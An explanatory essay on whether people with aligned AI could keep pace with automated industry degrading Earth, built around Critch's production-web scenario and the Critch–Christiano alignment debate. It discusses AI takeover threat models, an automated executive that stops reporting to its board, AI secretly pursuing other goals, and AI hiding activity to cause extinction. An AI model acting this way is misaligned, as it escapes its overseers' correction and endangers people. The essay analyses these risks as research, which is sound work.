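# Could people with AI tools adapt as fast as an automated economy changes the planet?

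## The scenario and the question

In a multipolar AI economy, AI systems belonging to many competing firms and states largely run the economy, and no single one is in control. No such economy exists today. Some researchers who study the risks of AI fear that it could make Earth unfit for people without anyone intending it. They worry about automated mines, factories, power plants and data centres, which could run and expand with little or no human labour and would not need breathable air or mild summers. Others reply that people would also have capable AI, and could use it to build shelters, grow food and repair the climate as fast as industry did damage. The two sides disagree partly about physics and engineering, and partly about who would own things and make decisions.

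### The production web

Much of the discussion goes back to a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in 2021 by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. The story describes what he called the production web, a network of automated companies that trade with one another and need nothing from people.

The scenario begins with competing technology firms selling "management assistant" software that reads a company's cash flows and correspondence and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can also direct their staff and settle quarrels among them, so they let it do both. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, which pushes others to automate too.

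The most automated companies close deals fastest, and they begin to trade mainly with each other. A small economy forms among firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. It grows to include manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, given raw materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. By then the network can run without input from outside companies. One member develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years machines have replaced nearly all the remaining staff, who leave on generous terms.

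Customers do well in these years because goods are plentiful and cheap. The low prices also keep competition law from being used against the companies, since authorities look for harm to consumers and find none. The companies switch from bank money to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the facilities are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. Resources that people need but machines do not (Critch's examples are arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen) are then gradually depleted until humans can no longer live.

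Critch deliberately wrote several versions of the scenario. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up with the trade, and governments demand regular reports from the companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and stricter countries either follow or become less important. In the retelling in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the lax countries do this because automated companies bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals. The fastest version takes about two years and ends with factories building more factories across the surface of the Earth. The same pressure drives every version, because those who automate further outcompete those who don't. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives if one member wanders off and another takes the lead. If he is right, reforming or closing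 a single company would change little, because a rival would take over its role.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, retells the story with a second version of the ending. It adds a damaged climate to the list of losses and leaves humanity to decide when and how to stop the companies by physical means. At best, a shutdown brings decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. At worst, it brings war with the companies, or people die before they can organise. Stopping the companies this late is dangerous in itself because people by then depend on the industry that harms them.

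The scenario is a thought experiment, not a forecast. Critch assigns it no probability and takes no position on how fast it could unfold, and Critch and Russell label their version as fiction. The scenario is useful because it shows how a result that nobody wants could follow from steps that each look sensible to whoever takes them. It doesn't specify how quickly the water would run short or what process would remove the oxygen. It also includes nobody who uses AI to protect people from the damage, and the optimistic reply addresses that omission.

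### How industry could make places unlivable

Here, a place is habitable if people can live in it without sealed, powered life support. People depend on such conditions far more than machines do. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list what a human body requires: oxygen, liquid water, air free of noxious compounds, tolerable radiation, pressure and temperature, and complex digestible food. Machines already work on the sea floor, in space and on Mars. Critch and Krueger add that people can visit such places too, but only with machines to keep conditions safe for them.

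From this they argue that most possible future states of the Earth would kill us, so a technology that unstoppably transforms the planet will probably make it deadly unless people coordinate to prevent that. This is hard to dispute for a random planet, but an industrial economy starts from a livable one and pushes it in particular directions, so the danger depends on how far and how fast it pushes. Most of the concern is about four ways the economy could make the planet unlivable.

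**Waste heat.** All the energy an economy uses eventually becomes heat, and a planet can shed heat only by radiating it to space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, stress that the resulting warming would persist after a complete switch to carbon-free power. Nuclear plants release heat that would otherwise have stayed in their fuel, and solar panels add some by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Wind, hydroelectric and tidal power may add none directly. The effect on the planet as a whole is negligible today and would become serious only if energy use grew many times over.

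**Greenhouse gases.** Greenhouse gases are already doing damage. Forster et al. (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put human-caused warming at 1.37 °C in 2025, measured against the late nineteenth century, and rising by 0.27 °C per decade. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels should fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, according to the Global Carbon Budget figures in Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026), but the researchers attribute part of that drop to war in Iran and expensive oil, and expect a rebound. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects automated industry to exhaust cheap oil, but says coal and gas could power it for much longer, so climate damage would limit their use before scarcity did. Automated industry could also run on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants if it grew somewhat more slowly,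 so the amount of harm from greenhouse gases is largely a matter of choice.

**Pollution.** Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe an economy in which poisons build up in some regions because they don't harm machines. Factory owners today have some reason to keep the air breathable because their workers breathe it. If a plant had no workers, its owners would have only the law and the neighbours to consider. The loss of oxygen in Critch's story roughly fits this route, but it is the least developed of his examples because he gives no mechanism for it.

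**Competition for land and water.** In the scenario that Critch and Tsimerman describe, most people die because farming pays less than covering the fields with solar panels. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* how AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable while total output rises. They use the title phrase for a wider process, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. Competition for land can kill people without any change in the climate, and better shelters would not protect them. For example, people who farm a valley can starve after someone else buys it, even if its soil and weather stay the same.

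### Adaptation, restraint and the measures of change

In this debate, adaptation means protecting people from environmental change, including through shelters, new food sources and deliberate repair of the climate. One example is a sealed and cooled apartment block in a region too hot for life outdoors.

Restraint means limiting the damage at its source, by law, by agreement or by moving industry elsewhere. The standard example of success is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that banned the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Critch and Krueger point out that countries signed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists found the harm. The Paris climate agreement of 2015 has gone less well. Governments agreed to try to hold warming to 1.5 °C, but Gulf News reports that in September 2026 the United Nations declared that the world would miss that target within years. Every limit on the damage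 also gives builders more time.

An aligned AI is a system that reliably tries to do what its user or owner wants. If a manager tells an aligned purchasing agent to find cheap steel, it will do so and report honestly on what it bought. But the steel may come from a mill that poisons a river, because the definition doesn't cover what anyone else wants. An aligned system may also follow instructions that its owners give out of fear. Suppose a board, worried about faster rivals, tells its automated chief executive to stop bringing decisions back for review. The system might warn the directors that they will dislike some of the results, and then do as they ask. Even if every company owned aligned AI in this sense, their combined actions could gradually lead to an outcome that every board regrets.

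Doubling time is how long a growing quantity, such as industrial capacity, takes to become twice as large. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, and three doublings would make that output eight times as large.

Forcing is a change in the planet's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre of its surface. It can be used to compare different sources of warming. Balbi and Lingam give 2.7 watts per square metre for the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air and about 0.04 for the waste heat of all present energy use.

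### What it would mean to keep pace

"Keeping pace" with a changing planet can mean that some people survive, that most of today's eight billion survive, or that people keep a good life outdoors. A few sealed settlements with their own power and food would be enough for some people to survive. Saving most of the eight billion means housing, feeding and cooling whole populations, wherever they live and whatever they can afford. Shelters can't preserve a good life outdoors, because the open air has to stay fit for people, and only restraint or successful climate repair can keep it that way.

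Ryan Greenblatt separates outcomes in much this way in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He considers a different scenario, in which AI systems that defy their makers seize effectively all power, but the physical side is similar. He says an AI with a very slight preference for keeping humans alive might boil the oceans and still maintain some people in a shelter, and that preserving the Earth would take more resources than preserving its inhabitants. For deaths from industrial expansion alone, he guesses a 15 per cent chance of extinction and a 25 per cent chance that a large share of humanity dies. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the percentages should be read as rough guesses. The claim that saving the planet takes more than saving people is more reliable, because it follows from how much of the planet each aim requires someone to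 leave undisturbed. He thinks even keeping people alive could fail if rival AIs were locked in an industrial race, could not coordinate, and each stood to lose a substantial share of its resources by protecting people, conditions close to those of a multipolar AI economy.

John Clark Levin disputes part of this picture. He argues that people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively as a by-product of rapid industrial growth, and he expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. If he is right, then whenever some people survived, most usually would too. His objection is strongest where there is a visible enemy and a moment to resist. It is weaker where the harm comes through rising food prices and worsening air over many years. Critch and Russell make the change in their story gradual because collective action against such change is difficult to start. People could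 therefore still keep pace in one of the three senses but not in another, so a claim about whether they could keep pace is incomplete without specifying the sense.

On one position, people with aligned AI could keep pace, because the same technology that speeds up industry would let them build shelters, produce food and repair the climate at least as quickly as the damage arrived. On the other, good tools would not be enough, because protection takes energy, land, materials and political priority, and people might no longer command them. The two sides part on five points:

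1. how fast automated industry would damage the planet;
2. what protection would cost and how long it would take to build;
3. how much AI help would add to that work;
4. whether people could still pay for it;
5. whether governments and firms would put human survival first.

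## The case that people with AI could keep pace

People who think humanity could keep pace expect humans to own and use capable AI themselves, though they don't usually deny that automated industry could do great damage. No single author makes the whole case, which combines an argument about what aligned AI would do for its owners, an estimate of how much energy an automated economy could supply, and some work on how hard it would be to wipe people out.

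### If machines can get electricity, they can get food

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the ending of the production web story in a 2021 exchange with Critch. In that ending, the companies still build factories and supply them with electricity while people run short of water and air. Christiano asked how this could happen if the companies' AI systems were aligned. He argued that an AI that worked for its owners would notice they were running out of food, and would work as hard to get food as it had to get electricity.

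The argument runs as follows:

1. The automated companies can still secure what their machines need, such as factories and electricity.
2. An aligned AI tries to do what its owners want.
3. The owners want to live, so they want food, water and breathable air.
4. Capable machines would find food, water and air no harder to secure than factories and electricity.
5. Aligned companies would therefore secure them, and if people run out anyway, the AI has failed its owners.

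Christiano doesn't say outright that food and air would be no harder to secure, but the conclusion needs it.

Christiano argued that competition would not stop a company from looking after its owners. He said an aligned company would also be fully automated, trade in the same network and produce about as efficiently as any other. Competition can explain why such a company produces so much, but it doesn't determine how the proceeds are used, and he thought supporting people would cost too little to put a company far behind.

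Christiano pressed Critch to describe what an aligned AI chief executive would decide as its company stopped benefiting people. The executive might have handed the work to other AI systems that are not aligned, in which case alignment has failed after all. Or it might still want to help people but accept smaller and smaller benefits for them to stay competitive. Christiano then asked why the company couldn't keep accumulating resources and still use them as its shareholders asked. An aligned executive that saw a catastrophe coming would also have good reason to explain it to the board. Another participant suggested that such executives would approach rival companies, whose own AI had reached the same conclusion, and negotiate a way out. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, agreed with Christiano that AI that reliably served its owners would remove most of the danger, partly because the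 great powers could force a slowdown.

Much of this depends on how strictly "aligned" is defined. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called an AI aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do", and Critch could accept that wording. But Critch counted an automated executive as highly aligned even if it stopped consulting its board, so long as the board had told it to. Christiano counted it as misaligned. For him, a system that keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a central example of the failure that alignment research tries to prevent. The argument is hard to dispute under Christiano's strict definition, but it leaves open whether anyone can build such systems. Systems that meet Critch's looser definition are easier to build, but that definition doesn't guarantee that their owners will have enough to eat.

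Christiano conceded that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining, and that competition could do harm through war or a scramble for resources that nobody securely owned. The argument also assumes that people own something. It explains why a company would feed its shareholders, but a person with no shares and no AI has nobody working on the problem for them. A company can buy food for its own shareholders, but if it cleans the air, it pays the whole cost and everyone benefits, so owners would have to act together.

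Christiano had earlier described a more general idea, the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that a group of people could gain about as much influence as a similarly sized unaligned AI by using a strategy like the AI's. Suppose that people control 99 per cent of all resources and an unaligned AI controls the rest. The people could split into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI, and each group could copy what the AI does, so together they should expect to keep about 99 per cent. By the same reasoning, people who begin with 1 per cent should expect to end with about 1 per cent. Whether they could live on that depends on how large the economy becomes.

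### A million watts per person

Shulman estimated how large it could become in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He started from energy, because an economy that can build its own workers is limited by natural resources and no longer by the number of people. Humanity now uses energy at a rate of roughly 10^13 watts. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17 watts. Shulman supposed that people could harvest 5 to 10 per cent of it. At the lower figure, with eight billion people, the sum is:

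- 5% of 2 × 10^17 watts = 10^16 watts
- 10^16 watts ÷ 8 × 10^9 people = 1.25 million watts per person

Harvesting 10 per cent would double that. Shulman used a round million, several hundred times what the average person uses today for everything, including transport and industry.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. If computers and robots became as efficient as living things, a million watts could run either AI equivalent to 50,000 human brains or 10,000 human-sized robots. Shulman considers that efficiency possible because biology already achieves it. At his price of $100 an hour, an AI working every hour of the year would do $876,000 worth of work. 50,000 of them would do about $44 billion worth a year for each person on Earth, which Shulman rounds up to more than $50 billion.

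The dollar figure overstates how well protected people would be. Shulman himself expects expert advice to become vastly cheaper relative to toast, because the supply of thinking would grow by a factor of millions while energy grew by hundreds or thousands. Shelters, food and climate repair are physical, so the energy figure is a better guide to how much of them people could have, and it is still very large.

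10^16 watts is also close to the most the planet could withstand. Spread over the Earth's surface, it comes to about 20 watts per square metre, several times the forcing from all the greenhouse gases people have added so far. If nuclear plants supplied the energy, all of it would be extra heat. Solar panels floating on the ocean would add much less, because dark water already absorbs most of the light. Shulman says that too many nuclear plants would eventually boil the oceans, and treats heat as the main limit on growth.

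He proposes getting around the ceiling by moving industry into space, where he estimates that the available sunlight and the capacity to shed heat are about two billion times what they are on Earth. Computing is the easiest industry to move because its product is information, which can be sent down by radio. A society this rich could also afford to keep the oceans free of solar platforms, and it could use sunlight in the Sahara to desalinate seawater and make more land habitable.

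People could lose nearly all their share of the economy and still have more energy than they do today. One per cent of Shulman's energy budget would give each person 10,000 watts, several times what the average person uses now. Wiblin suggested in the interview that redistributing 1 per cent of the world's output might be enough for everyone to live in luxury.

But people would still have to receive the 1 per cent, and Shulman relies on governments to make sure they do. States already redistribute a good part of what their economies produce, and in some countries public spending is half of output. If output grew a hundredfold and governments kept redistributing the same proportion, even people who could no longer earn a wage would be far richer than now. He thinks redistribution might also become easier. Heavy taxes today discourage work and investment, but once natural resources limit growth,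 a state could auction them and hand out the money with little of that effect. Limits on waste heat would have to be global, and governments might share out the permits partly by population, so that people with nothing else to sell would own permits that industry needed.

Shulman is much less confident about dictatorships. A ruler with robot soldiers and automated industry doesn't need people to fight, work or pay tax, and so has no practical reason to treat them decently. Shulman hopes international pressure and the freedom to emigrate would limit the abuse, but he says this could go "pretty badly". His abundance argument therefore depends on people keeping either political power or the goodwill of those who have it.

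### How hard people are to wipe out

Some people might survive without any of this wealth. *Extinction of the human species* lists what would have to happen for a catastrophe to make humans extinct. It would need to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand and respond to the threat.

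In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) describes a study of whether AI could cause human extinction, conducted at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy. Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate, not whether it would want to. A scenario in which civilisation collapsed but some people survived would not refute the hypothesis.

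Nuclear war didn't meet that standard. The world's roughly 12,000 warheads could cause a cataclysm, but the team expected some people to survive. They did judge engineered disease a plausible extinction threat, although an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change, like nuclear war, didn't meet the standard, because people could move to places that remained livable, if necessary to the poles.

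The exception was extreme warming from manufactured gases, some of which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. Vermeer writes that enough of them could leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. The full report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), calls this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though RAND found it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

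The team concluded that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to intend extinction and to control the physical systems required to cause it. It would also have to hide its activities, persuade people to help, and keep operating after the people who maintained it were gone. For warming, RAND reasoned that anyone producing gases on such a scale would have to conceal it from people.

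RAND's finding that extinction could not be unintentional is good evidence if people can still close factories, but weak evidence against Critch's story, in which nobody intends any harm and people can't close them. RAND's reasoning assumes that people who noticed the danger could stop it. In the production web, people do notice, but they can't shut the factories because they depend on them for food and everything else, so nobody would need to hide anything. RAND also studied AI as a deliberate attacker, and did not study an industry many times larger than today's that runs without human workers.

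The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that people would lose control long before they died out. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender. The Observatory argues that an AI in control could then kill the remaining people by any means, over as long as it liked. The comparison fits conquest better than slow economic change, but the adaptability argument does leave out that people who adapt by moving need to be free to leave and need land that nobody else has taken. Even if RAND is right, a few thousand survivors near the poles would satisfy its test, so the study supports only the most modest sense of keeping pace.

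### How much of nature people need

Wherever people went, they would still need crops, water and air. Wagner (2026) argues in *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* that they could get these from a badly depleted planet. The essay comes from the EcoResilience Initiative, a group that looks for the best ways to protect biodiversity and values it for reasons other than human survival. Wagner considers whether people could die out because vital natural systems failed, an essential resource ran out, or the collapse of one ecosystem brought down others.

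For the natural systems, Wagner estimated how many species people need. Each basic service, such as fixing nitrogen in the soil, takes between 1 and 20 species in a given type of environment. There are 85 to about 500 such environments, depending on how finely one divides them. Multiplying the species needed for all the services by the number of environments gives between 5,000 and 100,000 species, at most about 1 per cent of those alive today. Wagner acknowledges that the method leaves out some services and the species that support the ones it includes, and that it counts others twice. The estimate is too rough to show at what point losses become dangerous, but it suggests that people could survive very heavy ones.

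Wagner's discussion of resources applies directly to Critch's examples. If all plants and plankton stopped producing oxygen, the air would still hold enough for hundreds of thousands of years. Industry would have to consume enormous quantities of oxygen to use it up sooner. Rain renews surface water every year, and people could recycle and desalinate much more than they do. Farmers can keep growing food on poor soil with fertiliser, irrigation and lime. In each case, Wagner expects people to switch to a somewhat more expensive alternative once the resource becomes scarce, and capable AI could presumably help them find one.

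Wagner searched for the worst documented cases of ecological collapses that spread and found six. In one, a die-off of starfish turned kelp forests into barren seabed covered in sea urchins. None of the six brought down neighbouring ecosystems. Land devastated by volcanic eruptions or the herbicide Agent Orange tended to recover within 40 to 80 years. The Netherlands has kept perhaps 15 per cent of its original biodiversity, by one measure, and is among the richest countries in Europe. However, it can trade with places that have kept more of theirs, so its success doesn't show what would happen if the whole world were in the same condition. Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025) is far more pessimistic. It reports that the world has exceeded seven of nine planetary boundaries and that crossing several thresholds could make most ecosystems collapse rapidly.

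Wagner's reassurance depends most of all on time. At current rates, a mass extinction would take about 7,000 years. If the extinction rate doubled every year, as Binder thinks the output of an automated economy could, the same losses would take about 13 years. Extinctions need not rise as fast as output, and an industry powered by desert sunlight might destroy few habitats. *Relating Rates of Global Change, Evolutionary Adaptation, and Extinction*, however, compares the fossil record with a model in which species die out when they adapt too slowly, and finds that extinction rates rise along an S-shaped curve as the carbon cycle changes faster. Speeding up the change may therefore make little difference at first and then kill off many more species.

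Wagner accepts that losing 99 per cent of species would take a larger disaster, such as a war or a climate catastrophe, and treats ecological collapse as at most the final harm added to others. Automated industry that grew quickly and spread across the planet could be such a disaster. Wagner's evidence comes from local or slow damage, which left people time to respond and undamaged places to draw on.

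## The case that AI tools would not be enough

Skeptics doubt that the people who need protection would still control enough of the economy to pay for it, or have enough political power to insist on it. They can hold this view and still accept most of what optimists say about energy, food and human resilience. Critch has argued since 2021 that competition would take away people's control of the economy even if AI systems mostly did what their owners told them.

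### The executive that stops asking

Critch's reply to Christiano depended on what "aligned" means. Christiano tended to use the word for a property that a system either has or lacks, while Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. Critch thinks it unsafe to treat a nearly aligned system as perfectly aligned. As an illustration, he noted that 1 to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is almost exactly zero. The comparison holds only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them. His example of the automated chief executive, whose board tells it to stop bringing decisions back for review, suggests why owners might stop correcting errors.

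At first, regular reviews keep the company closer to the directors' wishes, but they also slow it down. The board drops the reviews to keep up with faster rivals, and other boards do the same. All the boards would like everyone to slow down, but they never reach an agreement. Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle.

Critch expects such companies to reach agreements on simple aims, like producing more, but not on complicated ones, like protecting what people value. Each board would be satisfied with its executive, given what rivals were doing, and no company would be looking after the air or water.

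Christiano called this executive misaligned and didn't think the case was even borderline. Suppose an assistant takes his employer's property and will return it only if she checks on him every day, which slows his work. Christiano would not call him a loyal assistant with a small flaw. Christiano also objected that a company maximising profit in the ordinary sense would have real goods to give its owners, but the companies in Critch's story stop delivering any.

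Christiano has the stronger argument about shareholders, but meeting his strict definition is not enough to ensure that an executive protects what companies share. Suppose 100 companies use the same air. A filter costs a company $10 million and prevents $50 million of harm, spread equally across the shareholders of all 100. A company that fits one spends $10 million to save its own shareholders $500,000, so an executive acting alone in their interest wouldn't fit it. If all 100 companies fitted filters, each company's shareholders would avoid $50 million of harm at a cost of $10 million. A strictly aligned executive would therefore propose a deal, but it might not get one.

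Another participant in the discussion offered a harsher example. Two AI systems each give 90 per cent weight to human values and 10 per cent to controlling resources. Each has learned to make its best response to whatever the other does, yet the only stable result is a ruthless contest that leaves the Earth uninhabitable. The participant doubted that this would happen, because systems that bargained so badly would probably also be bad at acquiring resources, and might cripple each other long before they could ruin the planet.

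### The price of looking after people

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how quickly a company or country would fall behind if it spent some of its wealth on people. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99 per cent of income and a more generous one reinvests 95 per cent. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the generous owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. If the growth rate of an owner's wealth is proportional to the fraction reinvested, the share falls by only about a third, which strengthens his point. Either way, the generous owner ends up thousands of times richer than at the start.

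Critch agreed that supporting people would cost almost nothing in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when several powers are racing to automate. He described two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In the first, a group of businesses begins to care only about efficiency. The change is too slight to alarm either culture's leaders, but it makes the first culture more productive, and the advantage adds up over time. When the second culture feels threatened, it lets similar businesses grow. By then, the first culture's leaders have little power to stop the businesses on their own side.

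Christiano asked why people who cared only about power would outcompete people who cared about human welfare and also invested for the future. Critch answered that anyone who wanted more influence would find it easiest to invest in the efficient businesses or copy them. He also thought groups with one simple aim might cooperate more easily than groups with many. Christiano wasn't persuaded, and the exchange ended without agreement. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors for free would do worse than one that sold them, so he saw no reason for producers to unite against the societies that own them.

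Critch never said how large an advantage he had in mind, so Christiano's arithmetic is more convincing. But that arithmetic applies only if owners who fall behind keep what they have. If a stronger rival can seize their land or power plants, they could lose everything because of a modest lag in the early years.

### Industrial dehumanization

In 2024 Critch renamed the danger "industrial dehumanization", meaning the gradual automation of enough industries to sustain an economy with no human workers or customers. He expected this to cause human extinction through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some combination.

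He put a 35 per cent probability on extinction because people lose control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level ability. He put another 50 per cent on people avoiding that but going extinct through industrial dehumanization, for a total of 85 per cent. By his estimates, people had a 65 per cent chance of getting past the first danger, and if they did, they would still have about a three in four chance of dying out by the slower route. He expected extinction to become unavoidable most probably in the 2030s and the last survivors to die in the 2040s.

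These numbers are Critch's personal judgment, not results from a model, and they have changed over time. In 2021 he gave at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would loosen control of their technology this century until people went extinct, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single system. The 10 per cent was a minimum, so exactly how far his estimate rose is unclear. The listing for Doom Debates' November podcast episode *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024) again gives his total as 85 per cent. In 2025 Critch and Tsimerman called such futures possibilities that people can work to avoid, without repeating or withdrawing the figure. Other prominent researchers give much lower figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has called a 10 per cent risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top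 AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

Critch's main reason for such a high number is that some people would let it happen. He uses "successionism" to mean accepting that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. He expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate the change, and to gain power from it until machines replace them too. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimates that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, already feel this way. Making AI more obedient wouldn't help, because it would be obeying owners who don't mind if humanity ends.

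Critch's evidence for these attitudes is informal, and what people tell a colleague about the far future may not predict what they would do as their own food ran short. A commenter on his essay raised the stronger objection that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. The harder problem may therefore be getting them to agree that extinction is coming and how to prevent it. AI could help with both, and if the decline were gradual, they would have years to use it. Critch would then need to explain how a small minority could prevail over everyone else.

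Critch sees some use for AI tools. He proposes building up the industries that serve people rather than machines, including healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. He wants them to profit enough from AI over about five years for humanity to "keep pace with machines", and to lobby for rules that keep people alive. Companies often capture the regulators meant to restrain them, and he wants humanity to do the same as an interest group. He co-founded a healthcare company partly for this reason.

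Readers asked how people could maintain such influence with no economic, political or military power behind it. Critch answered that he had no plan for that situation, because the remedy is meant to prevent it. Another reader expected automated industries to take so many resources that industries serving people would have none left. A hospital can't treat anyone without electricity, however much its owners care about patients. The remedy would have to begin while people still had money and votes, and to secure physical supplies as well as customers.

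### Losing influence and losing necessities

Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose that power without any successionists. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of economic output, and workers' pay has stayed close to 60 per cent of output for over a century. A person can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because somebody wants her work. If AI did that work instead, businesses would have much less reason to produce what she needs.

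*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, wages shrink towards nothing as a proportion of the economy, but people have income from shares or government payments and may live as well as they do now. Still, almost all economic activity eventually serves AI operations, and people can no longer direct the economy towards their own ends. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

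David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Wiblin that the English aristocracy had been through something similar. Before the Industrial Revolution it owned all the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but it mostly missed out on the new wealth. This is a good example of relative loss, but it doesn't show how people come to lack necessities, because the aristocrats still had enough to eat.

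AI systems could bid up the prices of land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. An aligned AI adviser might even recommend selling a wheat field to a solar company.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe how companies could stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people rely on, because serving AI is more profitable. Some necessities could become more expensive and eventually unobtainable. At the same time, AI could make thinking very cheap, so people might have endless entertainment or excellent plans for a shelter, but not the steel to build it.

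This would be worse for people who had already moved into shelters, because they would need filters, pumps and spare parts to breathe for as long as the air outside was bad. If the only factory that made a vital filter switched to making parts for data centres, residents might be unable to live in a building they owned outright.

People's shrinking share of the economy isn't enough to cause this by itself. Companies make many products that account for a tiny fraction of all spending, such as artificial limbs, because the customers can pay. People could also use AI and small factories to make their own parts. The danger is greatest where supply is fixed, as with land, or where people's spending falls in absolute terms as well as relative to the machines'. Kulveit and colleagues describe how both could happen but don't estimate how likely either is.

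### Whether there would be time to adapt

Some people think Critch is worried about the wrong danger. One commenter on his 2024 essay argued that AI able to kill everyone within a decade would be so advanced that it wouldn't need to displace people's industries first. It could kill people directly, or somebody could use it to, and the means of attack would be far more powerful than the means of defence. Critch agreed about extinctions completed within ten years, but his own forecast runs to 2050.

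Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, are more pessimistic in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider AI that is far more capable than people and doesn't want what people want. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described such systems rearranging the world for their own purposes, so that "we die as a side effect".

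The book's online supplement, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, explains why the AI might not spare the Earth even if it needed only a few solar systems' worth of resources. It would start on Earth, and the simplest way to reach the rest of those resources would be to use up this planet first. It might also attack people because they could build a rival AI. *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that living things contain energy that an indifferent AI could burn to reach its goals faster. In both accounts, people would have little chance to adapt. A shelter would not protect them from an AI that wanted the shelter's materials or saw the people inside as a threat.

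The supplement compares people to chimpanzees. Many humans care about chimpanzees and hardly anyone wants to exterminate them, but both chimpanzee species are endangered because enough humans care more about land and timber. The comparison shows that great harm doesn't require ill will. It is less useful for predicting extinction, because chimpanzees still survive, partly through human protection. They also never had capable helpers of their own, which the optimists expect people to have.

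The harsher view is most convincing if people's own AI is unreliable. An AI system that built shelters but secretly pursued another goal would not protect people, however skilled it was. Christiano's 2021 argument depended on alignment succeeding, and he has since become much more worried that it will fail. Semafor reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, and warned that most people could die. This doesn't contradict his reply to Critch, which was about what aligned systems would do, but it makes the reply less reassuring because he is now less confident in its main assumption.

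Even a successful AI takeover might leave many people alive. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that about half of living people would die on average after a takeover, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill nearly everyone. If he is right, survivors would still need food and breathable air, and they would have to adapt with whatever the AI let them keep.

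### Whether people would resist first

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the opposite complaint about the gradual scenarios, that they make people too passive. He criticises the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both describe how one kind of damage makes another worse, but Jedlička argues that they leave out the reactions that would slow the process. People would notice what was happening, argue about it and organise. Governments would also respond differently from one another. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's ruling party keeps tighter control over its economy, so a uniform worldwide decline seems unlikely.

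Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval that people bring about because they expect AI to transform the world. The upheaval could come before the technology does, and might even stop it. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, film and television writers in the United States went on strike, partly over AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

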